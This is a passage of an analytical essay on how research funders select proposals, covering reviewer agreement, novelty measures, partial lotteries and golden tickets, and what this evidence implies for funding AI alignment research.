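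The closest thing to such a test came from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, a stimulus law that gave the NIH unexpected extra money. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu, DiMichele and colleagues, 2015) compared two groups of grants at the NIH's heart institute: 458 funded normally because their scores met the cut-off, and 165 that the institute would have rejected without the stimulus money. The extra grants were shorter and smaller. Their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the regular grants.

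This only partly remedies range restriction. The institute still chose the 165 grants, so they may have been the best of those below the line, and with so few grants the study could have missed a moderate difference. Evidence from the NIH as a whole is also less favourable to the extra grants. *Project Selection in NIH*, a study of the same stimulus money, and its published version (2015) both found that regular projects produced more publications with a higher impact than the extra ones. Both results can be true, because the NIH-wide study compared output per project and the heart institute's compared it per dollar, and a smaller grant can produce less in total but as much per dollar.

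Conference papers offer another way around the problem, since authors often publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Haining Wang checked how often other researchers later cited 10,625 submissions that a machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Choosing the rejected papers with the highest average scores gave better results than choosing at random, so reviewers' scores carried some information even among rejected papers. But the reviewers were judging finished papers, which is easier than predicting how a project will turn out. Wang could also verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

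### Agreement between reviewers

Researchers can study whether reviewers agree without waiting for results, and they can include rejected applications. Graves and colleagues (2011) did this for 2,705 applications to an Australian funder, 620 of which had won grants. They used a computer to repeatedly draw new sets of reviewers' scores, allowing for how much reviewers vary, and checked which applications would have won each time. Haining Wang reports that 59% of the funded applications would have lost in some draws, and only 9% of all applications won in every draw.

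The 59% figure counts every funded grant that lost in at least one draw, whether it lost in a few draws or in half of them, so it is not the share of grants decided by chance. About two in five of the funded grants won every time. The result shows that a large group of applications near the cut-off could be funded or rejected depending on the reviewers, and that the choice of reviewers made no difference to a smaller group at the top.

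Discussion does not reliably bring different panels closer to agreement. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) had two panels score the same 65 proposals. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Pier and colleagues (2017) found that, in panels modelled on those of the NIH, discussion brought members of the same panel closer together but moved different panels further apart. Panel members can thus become more confident in a shared view that another panel would not have reached. Wang also cites a 2018 study by Pier and colleagues to support the point that disagreement between reviewers can simply be noise, which would make it a less reliable guide to neglected ideas.

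Disagreement between panels limits how accurately either can predict results. Suppose two panels of the same size score the same proposals, and each panel's score is the reviewers' shared opinion plus independent noise. If the two sets of scores have a correlation of r, neither can have a correlation above √r with the results. In the British trial of applicants' reviews, consistency was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine. If those figures are correlations of this kind, the highest possible correlation with results rose from 0.63 to 0.84.

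Actual accuracy can be far below the ceiling. Adding reviewers reduces sampling error, which averages out, but not validity error, which remains when all the reviewers share a mistaken view of what will work.

### Judging alignment proposals

In alignment, researchers have so far measured how well judges of proposals agree, but not how the proposed research turns out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark for whether AI models can judge safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores, and stated how confident they were.

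Baig and colleagues checked a researcher's preference between two proposals against the preferences of the two people who had scored the same proposals but had not joined that researcher's discussion. Guessing would give about 50% agreement.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
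| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise overall agreement between researchers. The only judgements that matched those of other researchers clearly more often than chance were the ones researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total.

Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of disagreements, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and the chance of success. But 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, which more time would probably have prevented. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the schedule in the paper supports this estimate.

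The low agreement may also be weaker evidence about real grant panels than it seems. All the proposals came from one AI model, and an automated filter had already removed some. If the rest were similar in quality, even good judges would struggle to rank them, which is another case of range restriction. A real funder would receive more varied applications, including some clearly bad ones.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gave 83%.

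The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the other models' results were not clearly different from chance. Agreement was low partly because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the human judges, had been instructed not to. Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

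Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, which makes the models hard to rank.

A formula makes these percentages comparable with the correlations from medical research. If two sets of scores follow normal distributions with correlation ρ, the probability that they put a randomly chosen pair in the same order is

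1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Agreement of 60% then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75. The researchers' agreement of 53% before discussion and filtering corresponds to only 0.09. The two higher figures would be lower for typical pairs of proposals, which are harder to judge, because the benchmark includes only pairs on which a confident researcher saw a wide gap in quality.

None of these correlations measures accuracy as the selection model defines it. The answers in TASTE are experts' opinions, and nobody has carried out the 135 projects to see which were worth doing. If most of the experts underrate modular AI systems, for instance, a model that correctly preferred a modular project would score lower. The figure of 0.75 therefore does not show that alignment researchers predict results better than the NIH's reviewers do.

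Researchers can score judgement against results when a task has a measurable goal. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. The participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The problems were not specifically about alignment, and because they were fixed in advance, *TasteVal* does not test whether a model can choose a good project. But the contrast with *TASTE* is a reason not to treat disagreement with experts as proof of poor judgement.

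### Better review or less reliance on it

A funder who learns that proposal review is inaccurate could try to improve it or give it less weight in funding decisions. The better choice depends on how well reviewers' shared opinion predicts projects' results.

Suppose a funder must choose one of ten proposals, and the shared opinion of all possible reviewers has a correlation of 0.3 with project outcomes. Given the consistency figures from the British trial, the combined judgment of three reviewers would have a correlation of 0.19 with outcomes, and that of nine would have 0.25. The six extra reviewers would raise the gain over an average choice from 0.29 to 0.39 standard deviations. If the shared opinion were perfect and only individual reviewers erred, the same six reviewers would raise the gain from 0.97 to 1.29, an increase about three times as large.

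The funder could instead draw two proposals at random, fund both, and keep whichever method works better. The expected gain would be 0.56 standard deviations if tests of the finished methods were exact, and 0.40 if the tests' measurement error were as large as the spread among methods. A gain of 0.40 is about the same as with nine reviewers whose shared opinion is a poor guide, and far less than with nine whose shared opinion is perfect. The second grant would probably cost more than six extra reviews, and the plan works only if someone can evaluate the methods afterwards.

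Nobody knows which of these cases better describes alignment. TASTE does not measure how well experts' shared opinion predicts results, and correlations with citations to medical papers are a poor substitute. A funder could begin to find out by recording reviewers' scores, funding some randomly chosen lower-scoring proposals alongside the top-scoring ones, and later testing the methods both groups produce.

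## Whether unusual research has more extreme outcomes, and whether reviewers avoid it

Advocates of divergent bets often claim both that unusual research has a wider range of outcomes than conventional research and that reviewers tend to reject it. Either could be true without the other. If outcomes vary more but reviewers judge unusual proposals fairly, a funder has no bias to correct. If reviewers mark unusual proposals down but unusual research has no wider a range of outcomes, the funder loses some good projects but little of the spread (σ) among approaches.

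### Measuring novelty

Most measures of novelty are based on the assumption that new knowledge comes from combining existing knowledge in new ways. A paper's reference list is a rough record of the knowledge it combines. If a paper cites two journals that other papers rarely cite together, it probably connects ideas that researchers usually keep apart.

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues applied this idea to 17.9 million papers. They counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in reference lists and compared that with what chance would produce, which they estimated by shuffling the citations between papers while keeping the number that each paper gave and received. Each pair gets a z-score, which is positive if the journals appear together more often than chance would produce and negative if they appear together less often. In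 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*. A paper's median z-score shows how conventional most of its pairings are, and its 10th-percentile z-score shows whether it also contains some unusual ones.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter measure. They counted only pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs with little in common:

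Novelty = sum of (1 − cosine similarity) over all new pairs

The cosine similarity of two journals is close to 1 if papers cite them alongside the same other journals, and 0 if none of those other journals overlap. One example is a 2001 paper that identified how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, acts on cells. The paper cited 42 journals, and nine of the 861 possible pairs were new. Its novelty score of 6.89 was in the top 1% of its field. The paper later prompted many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

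These measures miss breakthroughs that come from a new instrument or an unexpected observation. They would also miss much of AI research, which often appears at conferences. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) reproduced the relation between unusual pairings and citations in a database of almost 38 million papers, but it followed the original method and left out conference proceedings.

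### The outcomes of unusual papers

Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. The table shows the percentage of papers from the 1990s that became hits.

| Most of the paper's pairings | No unusual pairings in the tail | Some unusual pairings in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than the median paper | 5.82% | 9.11% |
| Less conventional than the median paper | 2.05% | 5.33% |

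In both rows, papers with unusual pairings were more likely to be hits. But the hit rate was highest for papers that were mostly conventional with a few unusual pairings, a group that made up only about 7% of papers. Papers that had unusual pairings and were less conventional overall had a hit rate barely above the 5% average. The figures cover only the most-cited papers, so they do not show whether unusual papers had more citations on average or failed more often.

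Wang and colleagues followed about 660,000 papers from 2001 for 15 years. They compared the most novel 1% in each field with papers that had no new pairings, adjusting for field, number of authors, international collaboration and number of references. A statistical measure of dispersion in citations was 18% higher for the highly novel papers, which would make the standard deviation at most 9% higher if both groups had the same average number of citations.

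Highly novel papers were more common at both extremes of citation. Their odds of being in the most cited tenth of their field, rather than the middle 80%, were 18% higher than an ordinary paper's, and their odds of being in the least cited tenth were 15% higher. If an ordinary paper had a 10% chance of each, a highly novel one would have about an 11.4% chance of being in the top tenth and an 11.1% chance of being in the bottom tenth. The difference was larger at the very top, where the odds of being among the most cited 1% were 57% higher, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.6%.

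The method may make novel papers look more successful than they were. The researchers counted a new pairing only if another paper used it within the next three years, so the comparison group may include some novel papers that everyone ignored. They also tested alternative versions of the measure.

Novelty seems to widen the range of citations fairly reliably, but it can go with either a higher or a lower average. Wang and colleagues cite Fleming (2001), who found that patents with unfamiliar combinations of technologies drew fewer citations on average but varied more. Foster and colleagues (2015) found that biochemistry papers introducing new chemicals, or new connections between chemicals, had both a higher average and a higher standard deviation. Azoulay and colleagues (2012) found that papers with a larger number of unusual pairs of medical keywords had fewer citations.

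*How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that novelty had little effect of any kind in education research. The study examined 8,715 education awards that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) made between 1990 and 2020. It used a language model to measure how far the meaning of each proposal's title and abstract was from those of earlier funded proposals in the same division. It then compared researchers who had received their first award with others who would receive one later.

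Gao and colleagues tested whether a proposal's novelty changed three outcomes (the number of papers, citations per paper and the standing of the journals) in each of four NSF divisions. Only one of the 12 estimates was statistically significant. In the division for research on learning, more novel proposals led to fewer citations per paper. If the tests were independent and novelty had no effect, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. But when Gao and colleagues compared the most novel 30% of projects with the least novel 30%, the more novel projects did better in three of the four divisions.

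This is a reason to doubt that novelty reliably improves average results. Novel research could still have a wider range of outcomes, because the study measured averages, and extra successes and extra failures could cancel out. The sample also leaves out proposals that reviewers rejected as too strange, and researchers who won two or more NSF grants, who may have been among the most successful.

### Reviewers' scores for novel proposals

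In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied reviewers by altering a real grant competition at an American medical school. Applicants submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, for a total of 2,130 scores. The team measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research.

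The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, about one standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this penalty. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, but novelty was not, so Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for differences in topic, applicants' publication records and proposal format. They could do this for only 689 of the scores. Without the adjustments, the penalty for novelty was 0.25 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Novel proposals did about as well as the others in the actual competition, apparently because they had other features that reviewers liked. The larger, adjusted figure is an estimate of how reviewers respond to novelty itself, and its accuracy depends on how well the adjustments account for those other differences.

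The random assignment gives firmer evidence about the effect of expertise. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant reviewers. A proposal from outside a panel's usual area may therefore regain some of the points it loses for being novel.

### Negative comments

Unusual proposals could also suffer because of how panels combine opinions. Haining Wang cites Lane and colleagues (2022) as finding that groups give disproportionate weight to negative information from one reviewer, and Carpenter and colleagues (2015) as finding a similar pattern in panel meetings. In the Carpenter study, discussion moved about one application in ten across the likely funding line, more often down than up.

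The Good Science Project, which proposes reforms to science funding, quotes a study in which a single negative review reduced a proposal's chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when its other reviews were good. Some of that drop would occur even if criticism got no extra weight, because when most applications fail, one low score can pull a proposal's average below the cut-off.

Either effect would hurt unusual proposals more than others only if their reviews were more negative or more mixed. In an experiment by Gallo and Schmaling (2022), 605 experienced reviewers scored mock review statements, and their scores varied more when the statements described higher risk. But Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) found that reviewers at 49 journals disagreed by about the same amount at all levels of novelty, and Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals.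 Reviewers may disagree more about projects that look likely to fail than about projects that are merely new.

### Researchers with risky records

Funders also judge applicants by their past work. Ke and colleagues describe a study by Veugelers and colleagues (2022) of applicants to the European Research Council, the European Union's funder of frontier research. Applicants who had published risky research were less likely to win grants than those who had not. This held for both early-career applicants and applicants with highly cited papers, so a general lack of citations cannot fully explain the penalty. Winning a grant made early-career researchers more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, but the study found no such effect for senior researchers.

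Results from other countries are mixed. Ayoubi and colleagues (2021), cited by Ke and colleagues, found that scientists with more novel work received lower ratings and fewer awards in a Swiss programme. In Japan, however, Jian Wang and colleagues (2018) found that projects with competitive grants produced more novel work on average than projects with internal block funding. This was true only for high-status scientists, and among low-status scientists the projects with competitive grants produced less novel work.

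In the largest study of the question, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined renewals of more than 100,000 R01 grants, the NIH's standard research grants, from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways: whether a grant's results were extreme, whether they disrupted earlier work, whether the investigator had moved away from previous research, and whether the research stood out from others in its field. After adjusting for characteristics of the investigator, institution and grant, they found that riskier grants were renewed markedly less often on all four measures. The difference was larger for new investigators.

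Reviewers deciding on a renewal can see what the first grant produced, so a lower renewal rate could reflect disappointing results. It could also reflect researchers' own choices, since someone who has moved to a new topic may apply for a new grant instead of a renewal. In records of only funded grants, this looks the same as a rejection.

### Lower average quality or bias

A penalty for novelty may be justified. If unusual projects are worse on average, as the unusual patents Fleming studied were, reviewers who score by expected results should score them lower. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. But they point out that if scores tracked true quality and novel work had more varied outcomes, scores for novel proposals should also have varied more. They suggest that reviewers may misunderstand ideas outside existing research and fail to see their potential.

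This argument is weaker than it first appears, because unbiased reviewers could give scores that vary little even when outcomes vary a lot. If reviewers know that unusual projects include a few great successes but cannot tell in advance which ones, a sensible reviewer would give them all similar, middling scores.

A third possibility is that reviewers judge average results correctly but the scoring rules ignore the value of a possible large success. Müller (2026) gives such an account in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, based on almost four decades as an applicant and evaluator. In his experience, panels reward detailed plans and preliminary results, which are hard to supply for a truly open question. This is his opinion, and he offers no new data. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, instead blame the averaging of reviewers' scores, because novel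 ideas are less likely to receive consistently high ratings.

The remedy depends on why unusual proposals score poorly. If they are worse, the funder should leave the scores alone. If reviewers underrate them, the funder could add points for novelty or train reviewers to recognise the bias. If the scoring rules don't account for large successes, the funder could ask for a separate estimate of how good a project's best plausible result would be.

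### Applying the evidence to alignment

Citations do not show whether an alignment method works, so a wider spread in citation counts does not imply a wider spread in safety value. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% when only citations from other fields were counted, but no higher odds when only citations from their own field were. An alignment method, however, has to persuade the people who build AI systems.

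Unusual references are also a poor sign of unusual assumptions. A researcher could apply an idea from neuroscience to RLHF and write a paper with many new journal pairings that still depends on all of RLHF's assumptions. A proposal for a modular system might depend on different assumptions but cite only standard machine-learning papers. The earlier example, in which a long shot added more than five conventional projects did, relied on the long shot's independence, which none of these studies measured.

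Even if the citation results carried over, a wider range would help only if developers could keep the good methods and drop the bad ones. Suppose a funder replaced ten conventional approaches with ten unusual ones whose spread was 9% larger, the upper figure implied by the citation data. In the selection model with a measurement error of τ = 1, the gain from selection would rise from 1.09 to 1.23. The swap would be worthwhile if the unusual approaches were no more than 0.14 standard deviations worse on average. This margin shrinks to 0.08 with τ = 3, and to zero without tests.

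Boudreau and colleagues estimated a penalty of about one standard deviation. A quality difference that large would far exceed any of these margins, so it matters a great deal to a funder whether such a penalty reflects bias or lower quality. The margins would be larger if unusual approaches had a heavier upper tail, as the results for the most cited 1% suggest, but only if tests could identify the extreme successes.

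The tests would also have to come late enough. Two years after publication, highly novel papers had about 25% lower odds than ordinary ones of being among the most cited 1%, and they moved ahead only in the fourth year. Selecting the most cited papers at two years would therefore have dropped too many of the novel ones. More precise citation counts would not have helped, because early citations were the wrong measure. This is validity error, and judging a modular system on benchmarks built for chatbots risks the same error.

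### Data that could settle the question

In a 2023 policy proposal for Brookings, Azoulay called on the NIH to analyse all applications, including rejected ones, to see whether the penalty for risk already exists when researchers first apply. He also proposed validating the measures of risk and running randomised trials of changes to peer review.

Even complete records would not show what the rejected projects would have achieved. The test that Lindner and Nakamura called for, which would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores, would. If the funder also classified proposals as unusual or conventional before review, it could compare unusual and conventional projects with the same score. If the unusual ones did better on average, reviewers had underrated them. If the averages were equal, the scores were fair as predictions of average results, but a funder looking for a single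 excellent method should still favour the unusual projects if they produced more of the very best results.

An alignment funder could classify proposals by their assumptions instead of their references, for instance by recording which of Dung and Mai's failure modes each proposed method would share with RLHF. It could measure results by testing the finished methods on models with planted faults and repeating the tests on later models.

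The main obstacle is the small number of projects. If true values follow a normal distribution and the tests are exact, a funder would need more than 1,000 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9% difference in standard deviation. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects in total. With 30 of each kind, a funder would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the standard deviation were about 70% larger for unusual projects.

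## Lotteries, golden tickets and funding the next proposals on the list

Reviewers' scores are a poor guide to which of two good proposals will turn out better, and they may be too low for unusual ones. A funder that can afford a few projects beyond the clear winners could choose them by lottery, let individual reviewers pick proposals that the rest of the panel would reject, or fund the next proposals on the ranked list.

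### How a partial lottery works

In a partial lottery, reviewers screen proposals and chance decides among those that qualify. One example is the 1000 Ideas programme of the Austrian Science Fund, which gives grants of up to €175,000 for risky basic research. Vingre, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program*, describe its steps:

1. Staff check that each application is complete and does not reveal who wrote it.
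2. Two members of the fund's scientific board score it from 1 to 5 on its potential to transform a field and on its research approach.
3. Two members of an international jury review each proposal with an average score of about 4 or more. In one recent call, 50 to 60 of about 220 proposals reached this level.
4. The jury meets and recommends some proposals for immediate funding. It marks others as worthy of funding.
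5. The board funds the recommended proposals and draws a similar number of winners from the others, using sealed letters.

Funders differ in how much they leave to chance. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, enters every application that meets a quality threshold into a draw (*Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases*, 2025). The University of Leeds used a much narrower draw for an internal fund, which Davies and Ingram describe in *Sceptics and champions*. Reviewers rejected 14 of 26 applications and funded the six that met all six criteria. They had enough money left for one more, which they chose by lot from the six that met five criteria.

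Supporters of lotteries make two main arguments. One is that panels cannot rank good proposals accurately enough to justify a sharp cut-off. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue for a lottery for this reason. Heyard and colleagues (2022), whose work Haining Wang cites, reached a similar conclusion from Swiss proposals and suggested drawing lots among those too close to the funding line to rank reliably. The other argument, which Wang credits to Avin (2019), is that a random draw is not biased against unconventional work.

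These arguments support different lotteries. Suppose a funder can support a fifth of its applications, a few of which are unusual. The unusual proposals are as good as the others, but reviewers score them one standard deviation lower, about the penalty Boudreau and colleagues estimated for the most novel proposals. The table compares four funding rules. The gain is how much better, in expected value, a funded conventional proposal is than the average one.

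| Rule | Share of the gain from ranking that remains | Chance for a conventional proposal | Chance for an unusual proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the top 20% by score | 100% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Fund the top 15% and draw half of the next 10% | 98% | 20% | 3.4% |
| Draw one in three from the top 60% | 46% | 20% | 7.6% |
| Draw one in five from all applications | 0% | 20% | 20% |

The narrow draw keeps almost all of the gain from ranking because it only swaps proposals with similar scores. It hardly helps the unusual proposals, because most of them score below the band. The wide draw more than doubles their chance of funding but loses over half of the gain from ranking. Unusual proposals are still much less likely to be funded than conventional ones, because the penalty keeps many of them below the threshold.

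Giving up this gain matters less when scores are inaccurate. With an accuracy of 0.19, the corrected estimate for the NIH, the funded proposals would be 0.27 standard deviations above average under ranking and 0.12 above average under the wide draw.

The argument from inaccurate scores does not apply to evaluating alignment methods, because developers can retest two methods that score nearly the same.

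### Trials that measured who applied and who won

The British Academy began its trial in 2022 with its Small Research Grants. Applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100, and about 60% passed the threshold each time. So roughly 660 applications a round now qualify for the draw, more than the scheme used to receive.

The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage also rose, from 11% to 17%, and the share going to Black or Black British researchers rose from 2% to 3%. Most of this increase came from a change in who applied. The Asian and Asian British share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, so this group's share of awards stayed slightly below its share of applications.

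Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation … change the characteristics of applicants?*, compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes. They found that the switch attracted about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionately large increase among Asian and British Asian researchers. They suggest that a wider pool of applicants could bring more varied ideas, but they measured only the applicants' characteristics and institutions. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research.

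A German foundation that funds new ideas in university teaching held a lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in 2024. Applicants sent an outline of at most 1,500 characters, and the foundation drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible outlines. It then received 461 full proposals and, after peer review, funded 152.

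Women received 38.0% of awards in 2022, when the foundation accepted the first 600 proposals to arrive, and 46.6% and 47.4% in the two lottery years. Their chance of success went from roughly a tenth lower than other applicants' to roughly a tenth higher. Everyone's chance, including women's, fell steeply from 2022, when the foundation funded 234 of 655 applicants. Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) nevertheless presented the change as a better chance of success for women.

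A fair draw cannot produce that improvement by itself, since it gives everyone the same chance. The short outline may have encouraged more women to apply, and a race to submit first probably favours people with time to spare. When the foundation introduced the lottery, it also added a second expert reviewer for each proposal. The evidence for a larger share of awards is weak, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.043 in tests that looked only for an increase.

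The clearer benefit was lower cost. Luebber and colleagues estimated that writing, reviewing and administering the applications cost €4.2 million, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to submit a full proposal had done so. But the foundation could not compare most of the ideas. With equally accurate reviewers, choosing 152 of 461 randomly drawn proposals raises average quality above that of a random choice by a little under half as much as choosing 152 of 5,792. Luebber and colleagues could not read the full proposals, so they could not assess their quality, and they did not follow the funded projects.

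New Zealand's Health Research Council also uses a draw, for its Explorer Grants for unconventional research. According to the Volkswagen Foundation, the council chose only three to eleven grants a year this way, which would make it hard to compare results. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) instead reports a survey of applicants, in which random selection was acceptable to 78% of those who had won a grant and 44% of those the panel had turned down.

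There is little sign that lotteries also lead researchers to propose bolder projects. In New Zealand, 69% of the surveyed applicants said the lottery had not changed how they approached their application. In the Austrian programme, only 60% of winners and 48% of unsuccessful applicants knew about the lottery when they applied.

### Trials that measured research results

The German Volkswagen Foundation ran the most informative trial. Between 2013 and 2021, its Experiment! programme funded 183 risky projects with up to €120,000 each, and in 2017 it added a lottery. *To fund or not to fund?* explains that a jury read anonymous proposals, rejected the weak ones and picked those it found most convincing. The other good proposals then went into the lottery.

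DORA (2025), an initiative to reform how institutions judge research, reports that the jury's choices and the lottery winners had very similar results, including in publications and patents. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) also reports no difference in the number of publications and patent applications. It reports higher shares of women and early-career researchers among the grantees.

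One would expect this result if the jury could not rank good proposals, but also if the jury was moderately useful. Suppose the jury picked the top tenth of applications and the lottery drew from the next fifth. With an accuracy of 0.19, the jury's projects would then be better by only about 0.17 standard deviations. Even if half of all 183 projects had come from the lottery, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger. Counts of publications and patents would also miss much of what makes a risky project worthwhile.

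In Austria, Vingre and colleagues compared 1000 Ideas with the fund's standard grants. Average citations did not clearly differ, but after statistical adjustments, the standard deviation of citation results was 23% larger for 1000 Ideas projects. The earlier studies of novel papers implied an increase of only 9%. A funder of divergent bets would hope for this wider spread.

Much of the extra variety in results may come from the kind of researcher who applies rather than from the lottery. The programme also offers small grants, hides applicants' names and openly accepts failure. Results varied almost as much among the applicants it rejected (standard deviation 2.97) as among those it funded (3.01). They varied less among rejected applicants for standard grants (2.52), but the difference between the two rejected groups was not statistically significant.

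Vingre and colleagues make the stronger claim that the lottery favoured researchers with more novel past work. Among proposals in the draw, researchers who scored one standard deviation higher on one measure of past novelty were 10.5 percentage points more likely to be funded, while outside the draw they were 2 points less likely. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre repeats the conclusion that the lottery changes what the fund supports.

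But a fair draw cannot favour novelty or women, because every proposal in the pool has the same chance. Any link between novelty and winning must therefore come from luck or from how the researchers set up the comparison. Vingre and colleagues warn that few proposals reached the draw and that the estimates are only indicative.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used golden tickets since 2017 in the Villum Experiment, a programme for unorthodox research. Reviewers score the proposals independently and without knowing the applicants' identities, according to Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review*. Each reviewer can also choose one proposal for support regardless of the other scores. Villum Fonden describes a slightly weaker right, saying its board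 can reject the chosen proposal if it has strong arguments.

In *Villum Experiment 2025*, the foundation argues against deciding by consensus because consensus panels may exclude breakthrough ideas that at first seem "unripe, too risky and even naive". *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that 31% of the grants in one round came through golden tickets. Other funders would also have many proposals to use tickets on. In Swiss data that Wang examined, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer whose vote was above the funding line.

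Nobody has published a comparison of research funded through golden tickets with research chosen in other ways. Bloch and colleagues (2026) studied the Villum Experiment through interviews and surveys, but Wang notes that they asked how grantees perceived risk. Kjær and Høg (2023), in *Fun and less fun funding*, found that grantees enjoyed working under the Villum Experiment's conditions more than under those of mainstream grants. The US National Science Foundation has proposed its own golden ticket trials in its 2027 budget request.

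Whether a golden ticket helps depends on why reviewers disagree. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal scores of 9, 4, 4 and 3, and give another four scores of 5. Both average 5. If every score is the proposal's true value plus a random error of the same typical size, the two proposals have the same expected value, and the 9 is mostly luck. The first proposal is a better choice only if the reviewer who gave it a 9 knows something the others don't.

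That supporter may be the only reviewer who understands the method. But Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave higher scores to proposals further from their own work, so the supporter could instead be the reviewer who knows least about the subject.

### A test on rejected conference papers

Wang tested how useful support from a lone reviewer is, using the same 10,625 rejected papers for which average scores had been somewhat useful. The papers had been submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, which publishes every reviewer's score.

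Wang compared several rules for choosing extra papers that the conference could have accepted each year. One ranked papers by their average score, which means continuing down the existing list. Another ranked them by their single highest score. A third used the variance of the scores, which is large when reviewers disagree, whether the outlying score is high or low.

Wang represented a golden ticket by taking the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores and removing the part that the average score and the number of reviewers could predict. This rule favours papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer. The benchmark was a random draw from all the rejected papers.

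The outcome was each paper's two-year citation percentile among submissions from the same year. The table shows the results when the extra places equalled 10% of the conference's accepted papers, or 686 papers in total.

| Rule for choosing rejected papers | Percentile points above the lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
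| Variance of scores | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One reviewer's strong support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Choosing by average score did 7.75 points better than choosing by lone support (interval 4.35 to 11.09). Its advantage over the lottery was larger when places were scarcer, reaching 10.69 points when the extra places equalled 1% of accepted papers.

The good result for the highest single score does little to support golden tickets, because papers with a very high score also tend to have a high average. The advantage disappeared when Wang controlled for the average and the number of reviewers.

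Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers much like the two proposals in the example above. The papers in each pair had the same year, number of reviewers and average score, but only one had a reviewer whose score reached the estimated bar for acceptance. The papers with such a reviewer ranked 0.17 percentile points higher for citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Choosing papers by the variance of their scores, a measure of general disagreement, did 3.02 points better than choosing by lone support but 4.72 points worse than choosing by average score. It clearly beat the lottery only when Wang used a three-year citation window or left out the papers from 2024. Earlier studies of disagreement conflict. Wang cites Barnett and colleagues (2018), who found no relation between disagreement and citations among 227 funded projects, and Xie and colleagues (2024), who found a positive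 relation in data from the same conference.

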